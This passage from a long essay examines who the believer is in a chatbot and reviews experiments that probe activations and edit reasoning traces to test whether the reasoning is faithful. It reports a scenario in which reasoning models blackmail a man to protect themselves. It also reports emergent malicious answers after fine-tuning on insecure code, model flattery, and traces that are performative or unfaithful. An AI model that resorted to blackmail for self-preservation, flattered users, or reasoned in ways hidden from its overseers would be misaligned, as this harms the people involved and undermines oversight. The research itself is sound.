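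Congdon uses switching to argue for a much smaller unit. He expects that a reply would still be coherent if two models alternated token by token, although he has not tried it. He concludes that threads exist, if at all, only token by token, because each token depends only on the preceding text and the weights that produced it. He may be right about how the text is produced. But if one set of beliefs predicted the alternating models' text, the pattern would belong to the conversation, because neither model's passes alone would show it. An interpretationist should therefore take the example as evidence for the larger unit.

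His other objection is more serious. If a user tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs change at once, but the thread continues. Chalmers's quasi-believer would then outlast the quasi-beliefs that were the reason for attributing anything to it. Keeling and Street avoid this by saying that a sudden change may bring in a new character. Congdon would rather give up the vocabulary of belief and say that models "predict" and "steer". This removes the question of who the believer is, but it also gives up the predictions that depend on attributing beliefs.

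### One believer or a thousand

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman rely on prediction more than the other authors discussed here. *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025) looks for entities whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman agree with Chalmers that the model as a whole is not such an entity. Goldstein has suggested that much talk of models playing roles comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs that fits the whole model. In his view, each conversation is roughly a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. He rejects the suggestion that these are merely "as if" beliefs and compares them with tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. By the same reasoning, beliefs exist if they are part of the best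 theory of behaviour.

Keeling and Street's preference for fewer minds is a problem for treating each conversation as a separate agent. If we put the argon question in 1,000 conversations and count each as an agent, each has its own belief about the answer. Four in five end at B, so listing their beliefs takes at least 722 bits. If one rule for the whole model, such as "it answers B unless the user insists on C", predicts 95% of the answers, listing the exceptions takes about 286 bits. The rule is then the better description as long as we can state it in fewer than 436 bits. The reasoning that favors two minds over four at the games table should also favor one mind over a thousand here.

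One objection to treating the whole model as the believer is that separate conversations do not share what they learn. If one user tells the model that a flask is rigid and another says that it has a movable piston, the model will treat the volume as fixed in one conversation and variable in the other. A single believer who accepted both descriptions of the same flask would be irrational, but two believers with different information would not. So a description of the whole model seems to fit its standing tendencies, such as giving way to insistent users, while a description of the conversation fits what it picks up from a user.

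Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument from the philosopher Grace Helton that leads to a similar division. Helton holds that something has a belief only if it ought to give the belief up given strong contrary evidence, and that this is true only if it is able to give the belief up. A model's weights don't change after training, so whatever they store seems to fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adjust to corrections and examples within a conversation. Helton's argument would then allow a model to have temporary beliefs that respond to the conversation, even if what its weights store does not count as belief.

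Goldstein and Levinstein think that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, and that questions about dispositions to act mainly concern the chatbot built on it. They are confident about representation, and argue that language models meet each of five conditions from the philosophical literature, for example that an inner state must carry information about the world and must affect what the system does.

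Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action, which matters more to an interpretationist because beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination. Some critics say that a system which only produces text can't act in the relevant sense. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that we would not deny beliefs to a human being who could act only by writing. They also cite experiments with games of bargaining and trust. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses the split, neither gets anything. GPT-3 tended to make more generous proposals after it had played the responder, and GPT-4 tended to ask for less as responder after it had been the proposer. To predict such a player, an observer needs to know what has happened in the conversation as well as the model's general habits. But Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence as suggestive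 rather than decisive.

Beckmann and Butlin offer a way to group conversations by persona, which they define as a stable, recurring set of dispositions that one can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. The helpful assistant is one example. Another appeared by accident when researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while a version trained on secure code gave none. Because personas can recur, a mind might be the model enacting one persona across all the conversations where that persona appears. Beckmann and Butlin call this the model-persona view, and distinguish it from an instance-persona view, which ties the persona to a single conversation. On the model-persona view, the thousand agents might count as only two or three minds.

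Some philosophers do not expect a single answer. Beckmann and Butlin report a proposal by Jones and colleagues (2026) that we may count language models at different levels in different contexts. Beckmann and Butlin also allow that one model might host minds of more than one kind.

### Whether talk of belief comes too cheaply

All these positions except Birch's assume that some part of a chatbot can sensibly be described as a believer. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are, and that this tendency grows as the systems get better at imitating human language. He advised people to keep reminding themselves how the systems work. In a 2024 note he explained that some readers had wrongly taken him for a reductionist about language models, when his concern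 was with the use of words.

Knowing how language models work doesn't always provide an easy alternative to explaining their behavior by beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, point out that models sometimes use new names for new things. A system that only passed on what people have written, as a photocopier does, couldn't do this, and they suggest that beliefs, desires and intentions could explain it.

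Others worry that interpretationism attributes minds to almost everything. Chalmers accepts that quasi-beliefs are this widespread. On his account, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover it. Congdon adds the example of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which we could interpret as wanting to know more about its user. He objects that Chalmers's account of threads would apply to ELIZA almost unchanged, although talking to a modern model is nothing like talking to ELIZA.

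The charge is weaker against Dennett's view, which already excludes the lectern because attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. The view excludes ELIZA for a similar reason. ELIZA followed a small set of rules for turning a user's sentences into replies, and anyone who has the rules can easily predict each reply word for word. A language model, like AlphaGo, has no such short mechanical description.

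Keeling and Street compare attributing beliefs with weak alternatives. One is the physics of the hardware, which nobody could use to predict what the model will write. The other is the fact that the model is designed to predict the next token, which by itself is almost no help. They do not consider simple statistical rules, like the search for an early complaint, which an observer can apply in seconds. Until someone makes that comparison, their conclusion that the character's beliefs belong in the best short description is a plausible conjecture.

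A more modest policy is to treat each chat as its own subject for practical purposes, without claiming that anything there has a mind. The observer can then change stance when another works better. Suppose a model flatters its users. An observer taking the intentional stance can predict its next reply by saying that it has inferred this user's opinion and wants to keep the conversation pleasant. The design stance attributes the flattery to training that rewarded answers users liked, which predicts that other models with the same training will flatter people too, and suggests how to stop them. This policy is enough for predicting a chat, but it doesn't settle where to look for the believer when the model is working alone on a long task without a chat.

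### Where the reasoning trace fits in

None of these authors seems to propose that the believer is a single reasoning trace. Beckmann and Butlin mention reasoning models as something a service might switch to mid-conversation, and Goldstein and Levinstein mention step-by-step reasoning as a sign that models do more than repeat patterns. We can still work out what each view implies for the argon question, where the trace reached C at token 600 and B at token 1,100. Suppose the user can't see the trace and the service deletes it after the answer.

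| View | What fixes the size of the unit | What happens to the belief in C |
|---|---|---|
| Birch | Psychological continuity, which he finds only within a step | At most a momentary state at token 600 |
| Keeling and Street | Prediction of the conversation, with as few minds as possible | Possibly nobody's, since it never enters the exchange with the user |
| Chalmers | Mostly memory passed from one step to the next | The thread has it, changes its mind, and keeps no memory of it |
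| Beckmann and Butlin | Internal links between passes | The virtual instance has it until token 1,100, and the links to it end when the trace goes |
| Goldstein and Lederman | Prediction by a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires | The agent in this conversation has it, if attributing it predicts enough |

Deleting the reasoning trace creates a problem for Beckmann and Butlin. They argue that a mind can survive a move to another server because the same model, reading the same transcript, rebuilds nearly the same internal states. Once the trace is deleted, the transcript has changed, and the model can't rebuild the states that depended on the trace. The links that matter to their argument continue through the trace's 2,000 tokens and then stop. By their own argument, then, a single trace may be a better candidate for one mind than a conversation made up of several traces and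 answers.

Keeling and Street face a different difficulty. They place the character in a workspace that the user and the model share, where anyone can check predictions about it. A hidden trace is outside that workspace, yet reading it makes the answer much easier to predict. In the earlier example, knowing whether the trace had named C reduced the number of bits needed to report 1,000 answers from 722 to about 275. If prediction decides what the believer is, they have to either extend the workspace to include text that the user never sees or accept that the trace supports beliefs that are not the character's. Once the service has deleted the trace, though, it is of little use for predicting the user's next exchange with the model.

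## Experiments that read a belief from the model's internal state at each step

A reasoning trace makes a model's answer much easier to predict, and the model's activations as it writes the trace may make it easier still. Several teams have trained small classifiers to predict a model's eventual answer from these activations, and some of these teams describe the predicted answer as the model's belief at that moment. If they are right, we can attribute a belief to the model at any token, even when the trace still covers several options.

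### How a probe works

The lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes for every token are called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these lists as its input. To train one on multiple-choice questions, researchers run the model on several thousand questions, save the activations, and record which letter the model finally chose each time. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

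P(letter) = softmax(W × h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one token, W and b are numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers then test the probe on new questions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, stress that the probe never has access to the text, only to the activations. If it does well, researchers usually infer that the model represents the information at that layer.

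Suppose a probe reads the activations at token 100 of the argon trace, when the text has only restated the question, and gives B a probability of 0.9. Someone who says that the model "already believes B" predicts that about nine in ten traces with this reading will end at B, which can be checked by counting. They also interpret this state of the network as a belief about argon, and counting can't settle whether that interpretation is right.

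Nobody has an independent record of what a model believed halfway through a trace, so researchers label every token in the training data with the letter of the model's final answer. In the argon trace, the label at token 600 is B, although the conclusion written just before it is that the answer should be C. A probe trained this way learns to predict the final answer, which may differ from what the model takes to be right at that moment.

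### Easy questions and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Their easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Most of these questions need recall more than reasoning. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Every question had four answer options.

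Linear probes barely worked. Averaged over all positions in R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, the best one found the final letter 31.85% of the time, when chance was about 28%. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep its answer available at every token. They therefore used an attention probe, which takes a weighted average of the activations at all the tokens so far and learns which tokens to weight heavily:

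P(letter) = softmax(W × Σ aₜhₜ + b)

The weights aₜ add up to 1. This probe found the final letter 87.98% of the time. An identical probe trained on random labels was right 28.24% of the time, which suggests that the first probe was reading out an answer rather than computing one. Without retraining, the first probe scored 67.77% for R1 on the harder questions, and the equivalent probe for GPT-OSS scored 50.74%.

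The team compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the answer early. In forced answering, they cut the trace off and made the model choose a letter at once. In the other, a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and inferred which option the first model was leaning towards. The team told this monitor not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

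Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model goes on writing what looks like deliberation after it has become confident of its answer. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder questions, all three started much lower and improved gradually. At the start of R1's traces on GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong about 40% of the time. The researchers also measured how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than the probe's. For R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, while for GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227.

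Part of this gap arises because the probe must always choose a letter, while the monitor may abstain, and an abstention can't count as a correct prediction. A monitor allowed to answer the question itself would probably predict R1's answers to easy questions well from the first line. The gap therefore shows that the early text doesn't reveal a leaning toward an answer, but not that the answer was hard to predict without looking inside the model.

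Boppana and colleagues also probed smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The probes' accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose with model size, from 55.38% for a model with 1.5 billion weights to 73.41% for one with 32 billion. The smaller models seem to need the trace for questions that the largest one can answer from memory.

The monitor also marked turning points, where a trace contained backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation. Boppana and colleagues counted R1 as highly confident in 215 of 522 traces on MMLU-Redux, because the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces had 2.0 turning points per hundred steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. The paper's abstract says that turning points occur "almost exclusively" where the probe finds large shifts in belief, but a rate about twice as high in the less confident traces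 is a much weaker association than that.

The evidence on timing was even less clear. On the easy questions, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large jump in the probe's reading as at other times. This pattern didn't appear on the hard questions, and GPT-OSS gave different results. The findings also depended on the window length and jump size the team chose.

Two of R1's traces illustrate the extremes. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe gave B more than 90% throughout. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in B rose to 90%. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, not Python 2, and the probe's reading moved to another option at about the same point. One would expect the text and the internal state to change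 together like this if the reasoning helped determine the answer.

An accurate probe can also save computing time, because the model can stop reasoning once the probe is confident enough. With R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. In both cases the probe's answers kept 97% of the model's original accuracy. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. The savings depend on the chosen threshold.

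### Answers that form while the model writes

A second study found almost the opposite. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine language models small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where the model has to work out B before A. The models were shown three worked examples with the steps written out, and they solved nearly all the problems.

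The team trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems and tested each probe on 2,000 others that shared no sums with them. In a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, the best probes at positions before the trace correctly predicted the value of A 17.9% of the time and the value of B 50.5% of the time. During the trace, the best probes were right at least 97% of the time for A and every time for B. All nine models showed the same pattern. The accuracy for each variable usually rose a few tokens before its value appeared in the text.

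Kudo and colleagues then used a method called activation patching to test whether the answer depended on these internal states. They saved the model's activations on one problem, then ran it on a second problem with a different answer and replaced some of its activations with the saved ones, keeping the written text fixed. If the model then gave the first problem's answer, the patched activations must have influenced it. Patching the later steps of the trace often had this effect, but patching the original question had little effect. For example, when the model was about to write "B = 5", patching the trace's copy of "B = 2 + 3" changed the result, but patching the same equation in the question hardly did. In some model families the question had a slightly stronger influence.

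In preliminary results posted to a forum, a researcher also failed to find early answers. The tests used five versions of Qwen1.5, an older model with no special training in reasoning, on simple arithmetic questions with three options. Linear probes did little better than chance until the result appeared in the text, and forced answers were barely better three-fifths of the way through than at the start. The researcher also restarted the models ten times from the end of each sentence, and the new traces nearly always reached the right answer if the original had. The outcome was therefore highly predictable by rerunning the model, although the probes found no sign of the answer in its internal state before then.

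The researcher also trained probes on the forced answers instead of the final ones, so that the labels would reflect any change of mind. The early results looked promising, but the probes had mostly learned the models' tendency to favour particular letters at particular points in the trace. When the researcher balanced the data to remove this pattern, the signal largely disappeared.

These findings are compatible with those of Boppana and colleagues because the tasks differ. A model may be able to recall a historical term while it is still reading the question, but it has to find B before it can find A, and it seems to do this mostly while writing. The same explanation fits the harder questions in *Reasoning Theater*, on which the probe improved gradually. Differences between the probes probably don't explain the whole contrast. Linear probes also failed on R1's free-form traces, but Kudo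 and colleagues could train a probe for each position because their problems had a fixed layout, and their patching results didn't depend on probes.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, provide better evidence for this explanation, because they applied one method to several tasks. They trained probes on the last token before the trace, in five models without special reasoning training, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the models:

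| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The more the trace improved the model's accuracy, the harder it usually was to read the answer before the trace was written. But on anachronisms, writing a trace raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B by 12 percentage points, although the probe was already almost perfect.

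Decisions about what to do also become readable at different points in different studies. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes read whether a reasoning model would use a tool, such as a search engine, before it had written any reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, probes for the decision did no better than a classifier that used only the text, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.68. The AUC reached 0.976 only at the end.

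### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe might find a state that correlates with the model's answer but plays no part in producing it, just as a street thermometer can predict ice cream sales without affecting them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes two conditions that philosophers have proposed for a state to represent something. The information condition is that the state correlates with the thing, and the use condition is that the state guides later processing and behaviour accordingly. A probe tests only the information condition, and correlations are easy to find.

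Researchers usually test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by changing the internal state and checking whether the model's behavior changes to match. Chalmers gives the example of a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When researchers altered the activations so that a black piece read as a white one, the network's moves changed accordingly. This makes it much more plausible that the network uses a model of the board.

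Cox and colleagues found the direction that separated "yes" from "no" answers in the model's activations before the reasoning trace, then pushed the activations along it at every later token. Answers flipped more often than when they pushed equally hard in a random direction. In one example, the model had correctly judged that a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was implausible. After the push, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion didn't follow from it.

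Cox and colleagues point out that the push continued through the tokens where the model gave its answer, so it may have acted directly on the answer and not on an earlier belief. In the one reasoning model they tested, probes had some success at reading the answer, but pushing rarely changed it. Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with decisions to use a tool, flipping between 7% and 79% of them depending on the model and the test. The trace often then justified the new decision.

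Another possibility is that the probe has picked up which option the model is about to mention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on an artificial reasoning task by placing probes just before the model named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while one for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. Swapping in the activations from just before a different candidate changed the next name in 70% of cases, but almost never changed the final answer. At least at those points, an observer who attributed a belief about the answer to the model would have mistaken information about its next few words for that belief.

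That result didn't carry over to a setting closer to *Reasoning Theater*. Han and colleagues used an attention probe on Qwen3-8B as it answered MMLU questions with its reasoning switched on. The probe beat the obvious guess by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next letter mentioned. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%. This is good evidence that the probe was reading something about the model, since a probe that solved the questions itself would have made different mistakes. Han and colleagues couldn't identify why the results differed between the two settings, because they had changed the model, the task, the probe and the positions at once.

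### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a larger programme, which he calls thought logging, to build a system that takes the full computational facts about an AI system and produces a running list of its attitudes, such as its goals and judgements, with a degree of confidence where appropriate. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He expects the work to take decades.

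A log of this kind has to choose a grain for each entry. Like Goldstein and Levinstein, Chalmers looks for passing attitudes, which he calls occurrent, in a network's activations, and for standing ones, which he calls dispositional, in its weights. For the argon question, a log might include all of these:

| Entry | When it applies | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Judges that C is right | Around token 600 | The next few sentences |
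| Judges that B is right | From token 1,100 to the end of the trace | The final letter |
| Believes that an inert gas makes no difference in a rigid flask | Whenever the model gets such a question | Most of its answers over a thousand runs |

Chalmers allows for such mixtures. When a model's verdict depends on how someone asks the question, he suggests that the model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief on the matter.

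The entry for token 600 must also record the right attitude. The model may have judged that C was right, or only supposed it to see where it led. Chalmers notes that existing probes mostly find states that resemble belief and do not obviously extend to other attitudes. Friedman and Duede raise a related worry about acceptance, which is treating something as settled for the purpose at hand without believing it, as a barrister does with a client's innocence. Acceptance may change when only the practical stakes change, but belief should not. They argue that current probes are too coarse to tell the two apart, and that researchers have to watch how the model behaves across many situations.

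Thought logging would also require long descriptions, because standard methods need a separate probe for every proposition. The probes that Han and colleagues trained on the artificial task had 20,480 parameters each for Qwen3.5-4B. An answer to a four-option question takes at most two bits, so even at one bit per parameter, such a probe would have to predict more than 10,000 answers perfectly before it saved as many bits as it takes to specify. That isn't a problem for a widely used model, but it makes a probe a poor way to describe a single trace.

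### When the activations seem settled and the text does not

In the "New World Order" trace, one observer might say that R1 had settled on B and that the rest of its reasoning wouldn't change its answer, while another might say that it was still deciding. They disagree partly because they are predicting different things. The first account is better at predicting the final answer, and the second is better at predicting the next few sentences.

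The choice of grain also explains part of it. Before the first token of reasoning, every run of the same question has the same context and therefore the same activations, so even the best probe can only give the model's overall probability of answering B, which was about 0.80 in the argon example. An early reading describes what the model tends to answer to that exact wording of the question. A probe can tell one trace from another only after random sampling has made their texts differ.

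The observers still disagree about one event, whether the model had settled on B. Suppose the rest of the trace had contained a persuasive argument for C. If the model had settled on B, it should still answer B, and if it was undecided, its answer should follow the argument. This test can separate the observers' views, whereas Jones's and Brown's rival predictions were equally successful. Stopping the model early and making it answer isn't enough, because an undecided model would also give its best guess, like a student who has to hand in her paper early.

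Cox and colleagues ran a version of this test on their small models. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning they wrote. But a trace with a deliberate mistake changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, even though the probes had been nearly perfect on that task before the trace began. Both results make sense if the model took an answer to be right and gave it up when the reasoning pointed the other way, as people often do with their own beliefs. Describing the model as "settled" or "undecided" doesn't predict both.

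If R1 is similar, "performative" is too strong a word for its traces on easy questions, since someone who is sure of an answer may still go through the other options to check it. But those small models had no training in long reasoning, and intervening on the activations of the one reasoning model in the study had little effect. Testing whether R1 would give up its early answer requires editing its trace.

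## Experiments that change the reasoning trace

Researchers edited the written steps of language models before the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied a chat model with 175 billion weights that wrote out its steps because the prompt asked for them. Anyone who reads such steps as a person's reasoning will expect changes to them to have the effects they would have on a pupil doing a sum. If a teacher takes away the pupil's paper halfway through, the pupil may not know the answer. If the teacher secretly alters a figure in the working, the pupil will probably carry the error through to the end or notice it and correct it.

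Lanham and colleagues made both kinds of change on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces for each question, and the average trace had four sentences. To test truncation, they cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. To test corruption, they had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then let the chat model continue from there. The table gives results for five of the sets. Its figures for changed answers are averages over the places where the team cut or altered the traces.

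| Questions | Answers changed by a cut | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation of a text (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
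| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning steps had a large effect on the answer in algebra and almost none in school science, which fits later evidence from probes that models already have some easy answers before they start reasoning. The results for logic questions are odder, because the steps often changed the answer without making it more accurate. An observer can still use these steps to attribute beliefs, since the observer can predict a conclusion from a bad argument as well as from a good one.

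When an answer stayed the same after the reasoning was cut, Lanham and colleagues took this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces when its conclusion is already certain. Such an answer is evidence against saying that the model chose B because of the missing sentences, but not against saying that it believes B.

### Replacing one sentence at a time

Traces of four sentences are a poor guide to traces of several thousand tokens. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-weight reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten hard mathematics questions that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The average trace had 144 sentences. The team went back to the start of each sentence and let the model write the rest of the trace again 100 times. Then they compared the final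 answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence of different meaning. Their measure of importance, in bits, is

importance = Σ p′(a) × log₂ (p′(a) / p(a))

where p(a) is the chance of answer a with the original sentence, and p′(a) is its chance with a different one. Suppose that the argon trace ends at C two times in three when it includes "so the answer should be C", and one time in twenty when the model writes something else at that point. The importance of the sentence is then 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.33) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.67), or about 1.25 bits. This is also the number of extra bits per answer that an observer would need if he wrongly thought the sentence was there.

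The choice of test changed which sentences looked important. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations affected the answer most. When they let it continue, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more. A forced answer can't show the effect of a plan that the model hasn't yet carried out, and a calculation may be inevitable once the plan is set. For example, one question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The trace starts by assuming that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which would give 20. (The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary.) An observer who has read the plan can predict the multiplication, so reading it adds very little.

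This is the kind of compression Dennett has in mind, since one attributed intention predicts many later sentences. But the evidence comes mainly from twenty traces by one model, on questions chosen because its answers varied. The team also left out everything after the point where the model gave the same answer in over 98% of its attempts. When they instead blocked the network's attention to one sentence at a time, the effects on later sentences agreed only loosely with the resampling results (average correlation 0.20).

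Another problem with deleting a sentence is that the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling until the content no longer reappeared. They used an invented scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair, apparently to protect themselves. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including a version of R1.

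Some sentences in these traces put the model's survival above ethics. They disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them changed the outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the same kind of scale. An observer who ignored them would lose one bit only after hundreds of traces. Sentences in which the model planned the threat were harder to remove and had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival is closer to a rationalisation than to a cause.

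That conclusion holds for the sentences, but it doesn't settle whether the model wanted to survive. Removing a sentence that expresses a desire doesn't necessarily remove the desire. The prompt describing the threat to the model stayed in place throughout, and a desire that came from the prompt would not have to be stated in the reasoning trace. Testing for the desire requires changing the situation so that blackmail no longer protects the model.

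The same team found a weakness in tests that insert text from outside. They tried to deter blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or mentioned other options. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other traces changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with similar meaning that the model produced at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. All these samples continue the same text, so the network is in the same state before each of them, and any difference must come from the new sentence. Corruption tests like Lanham and colleagues' may therefore understate how much a model depends on its trace, because a model can ignore inserted text that is unlike what it would write itself.

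*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tries to sort every step into "true-thinking" steps, which the model follows to reach its answer, and "decorative" steps, which have little effect on the answer. The test makes small random changes to the numbers in a step, both with the earlier steps intact and with them altered too. Altering the earlier steps is useful because a step that repeats an earlier result may seem to have no effect only because the model can still find that result elsewhere.

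Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work by Weiyan Shi and others in which between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. This counts against treating each sentence as a separate belief that affects the answer. It is less of a problem when the whole trace is the unit, because a description of the whole trace need not give every sentence a role in producing the answer, just as a summary of an argument need not mention every arithmetic check.

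### Traces about the wrong maze

A more radical test replaces all the reasoning during training. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search method that keeps a list of cells to try, always picks the one with the lowest estimated total distance, and records each cell it opens or closes. Because the rules of A* are exact, a program could check every line of a model's trace, which nobody can do for ordinary English.

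The team trained some models on 500,000 mazes with the correct traces. For other models, they shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with its correct route but the search record of a different maze.

| Training data | Correct routes on new mazes of the same type | Correct routes that had a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, route only | 10.0% | No trace |
| Mazes without loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
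| Mazes without loops, shuffled traces | 83.3% | 0% |
| Mazes with loops, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Mazes with loops, shuffled traces | 89.1% | 0% |

Irrelevant traces helped as much as correct ones, and sometimes far more. As the proportion of shuffled traces rose, accuracy fell and then recovered. The team infers that a consistent form matters more than correct content.

If a model learned from shuffled traces, its trace is useless as evidence of what it believes. A reader who took the trace literally would think the model believed in walls that aren't there, and would predict a route through a different maze. Simply predicting that the model will solve the maze it was given requires no trace and is right 83.3% of the time for mazes without loops. This is the clearest case in which attributing beliefs from a trace fails the predictive test.

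It is less clear how far the result extends to ordinary reasoning models, because the researchers had trained these models to write about the wrong maze. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers doesn't teach models to do this, but it doesn't penalize it either. Valmeekam and colleagues applied such training to the models that had learned from correct traces. For mazes with loops, the share of correct routes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct routes that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For mazes without loops, nearly all the traces stayed valid.

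The fall in validity is striking, but the check is strict, because one illegal move makes a trace of thousands of tokens invalid. If a pupil miscopies one line of a long calculation, her proof is invalid, but her working may still show what she will conclude. Testing whether the invalid traces had lost their connection with the routes would require altering the traces and seeing whether the routes changed.

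The group reports largely similar results after further training an existing model with eight billion weights. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), two smaller models also answered well after learning from incorrect traces, but less well than after learning from correct ones. Because the leading companies hide raw traces, outsiders mostly run these experiments on open models. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures found in small open models may not occur in the newest products.

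Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop treating intermediate tokens as thoughts. Their best-known target is the "aha" that DeepSeek's researchers noticed in R1's traces. When a person says "aha", something has already changed in their head. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that R1's next forward pass differs from the one before only by the presence of that token. They are right that the word need not report an insight. But resampling results suggest that a sentence of doubt can change how the trace continues, so the word may help to bring about the change that a human "aha" announces. Kambhampati and colleagues leave room for this, since they exempt research on how the tokens help the model itself, such as Bogdan and colleagues' work, from their criticism.

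### Reasoning in dots and in numbers

If irrelevant words can help a model, it may not need words at all. Lanham and colleagues replaced whole traces with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy over answering immediately. But Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that dots can help. They trained a very small model, with 34 million weights, to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero under a simplified kind of addition. With dots before the answer, it was right every time, while similar models without dots failed. On a related task, accuracy with dots was 94%.

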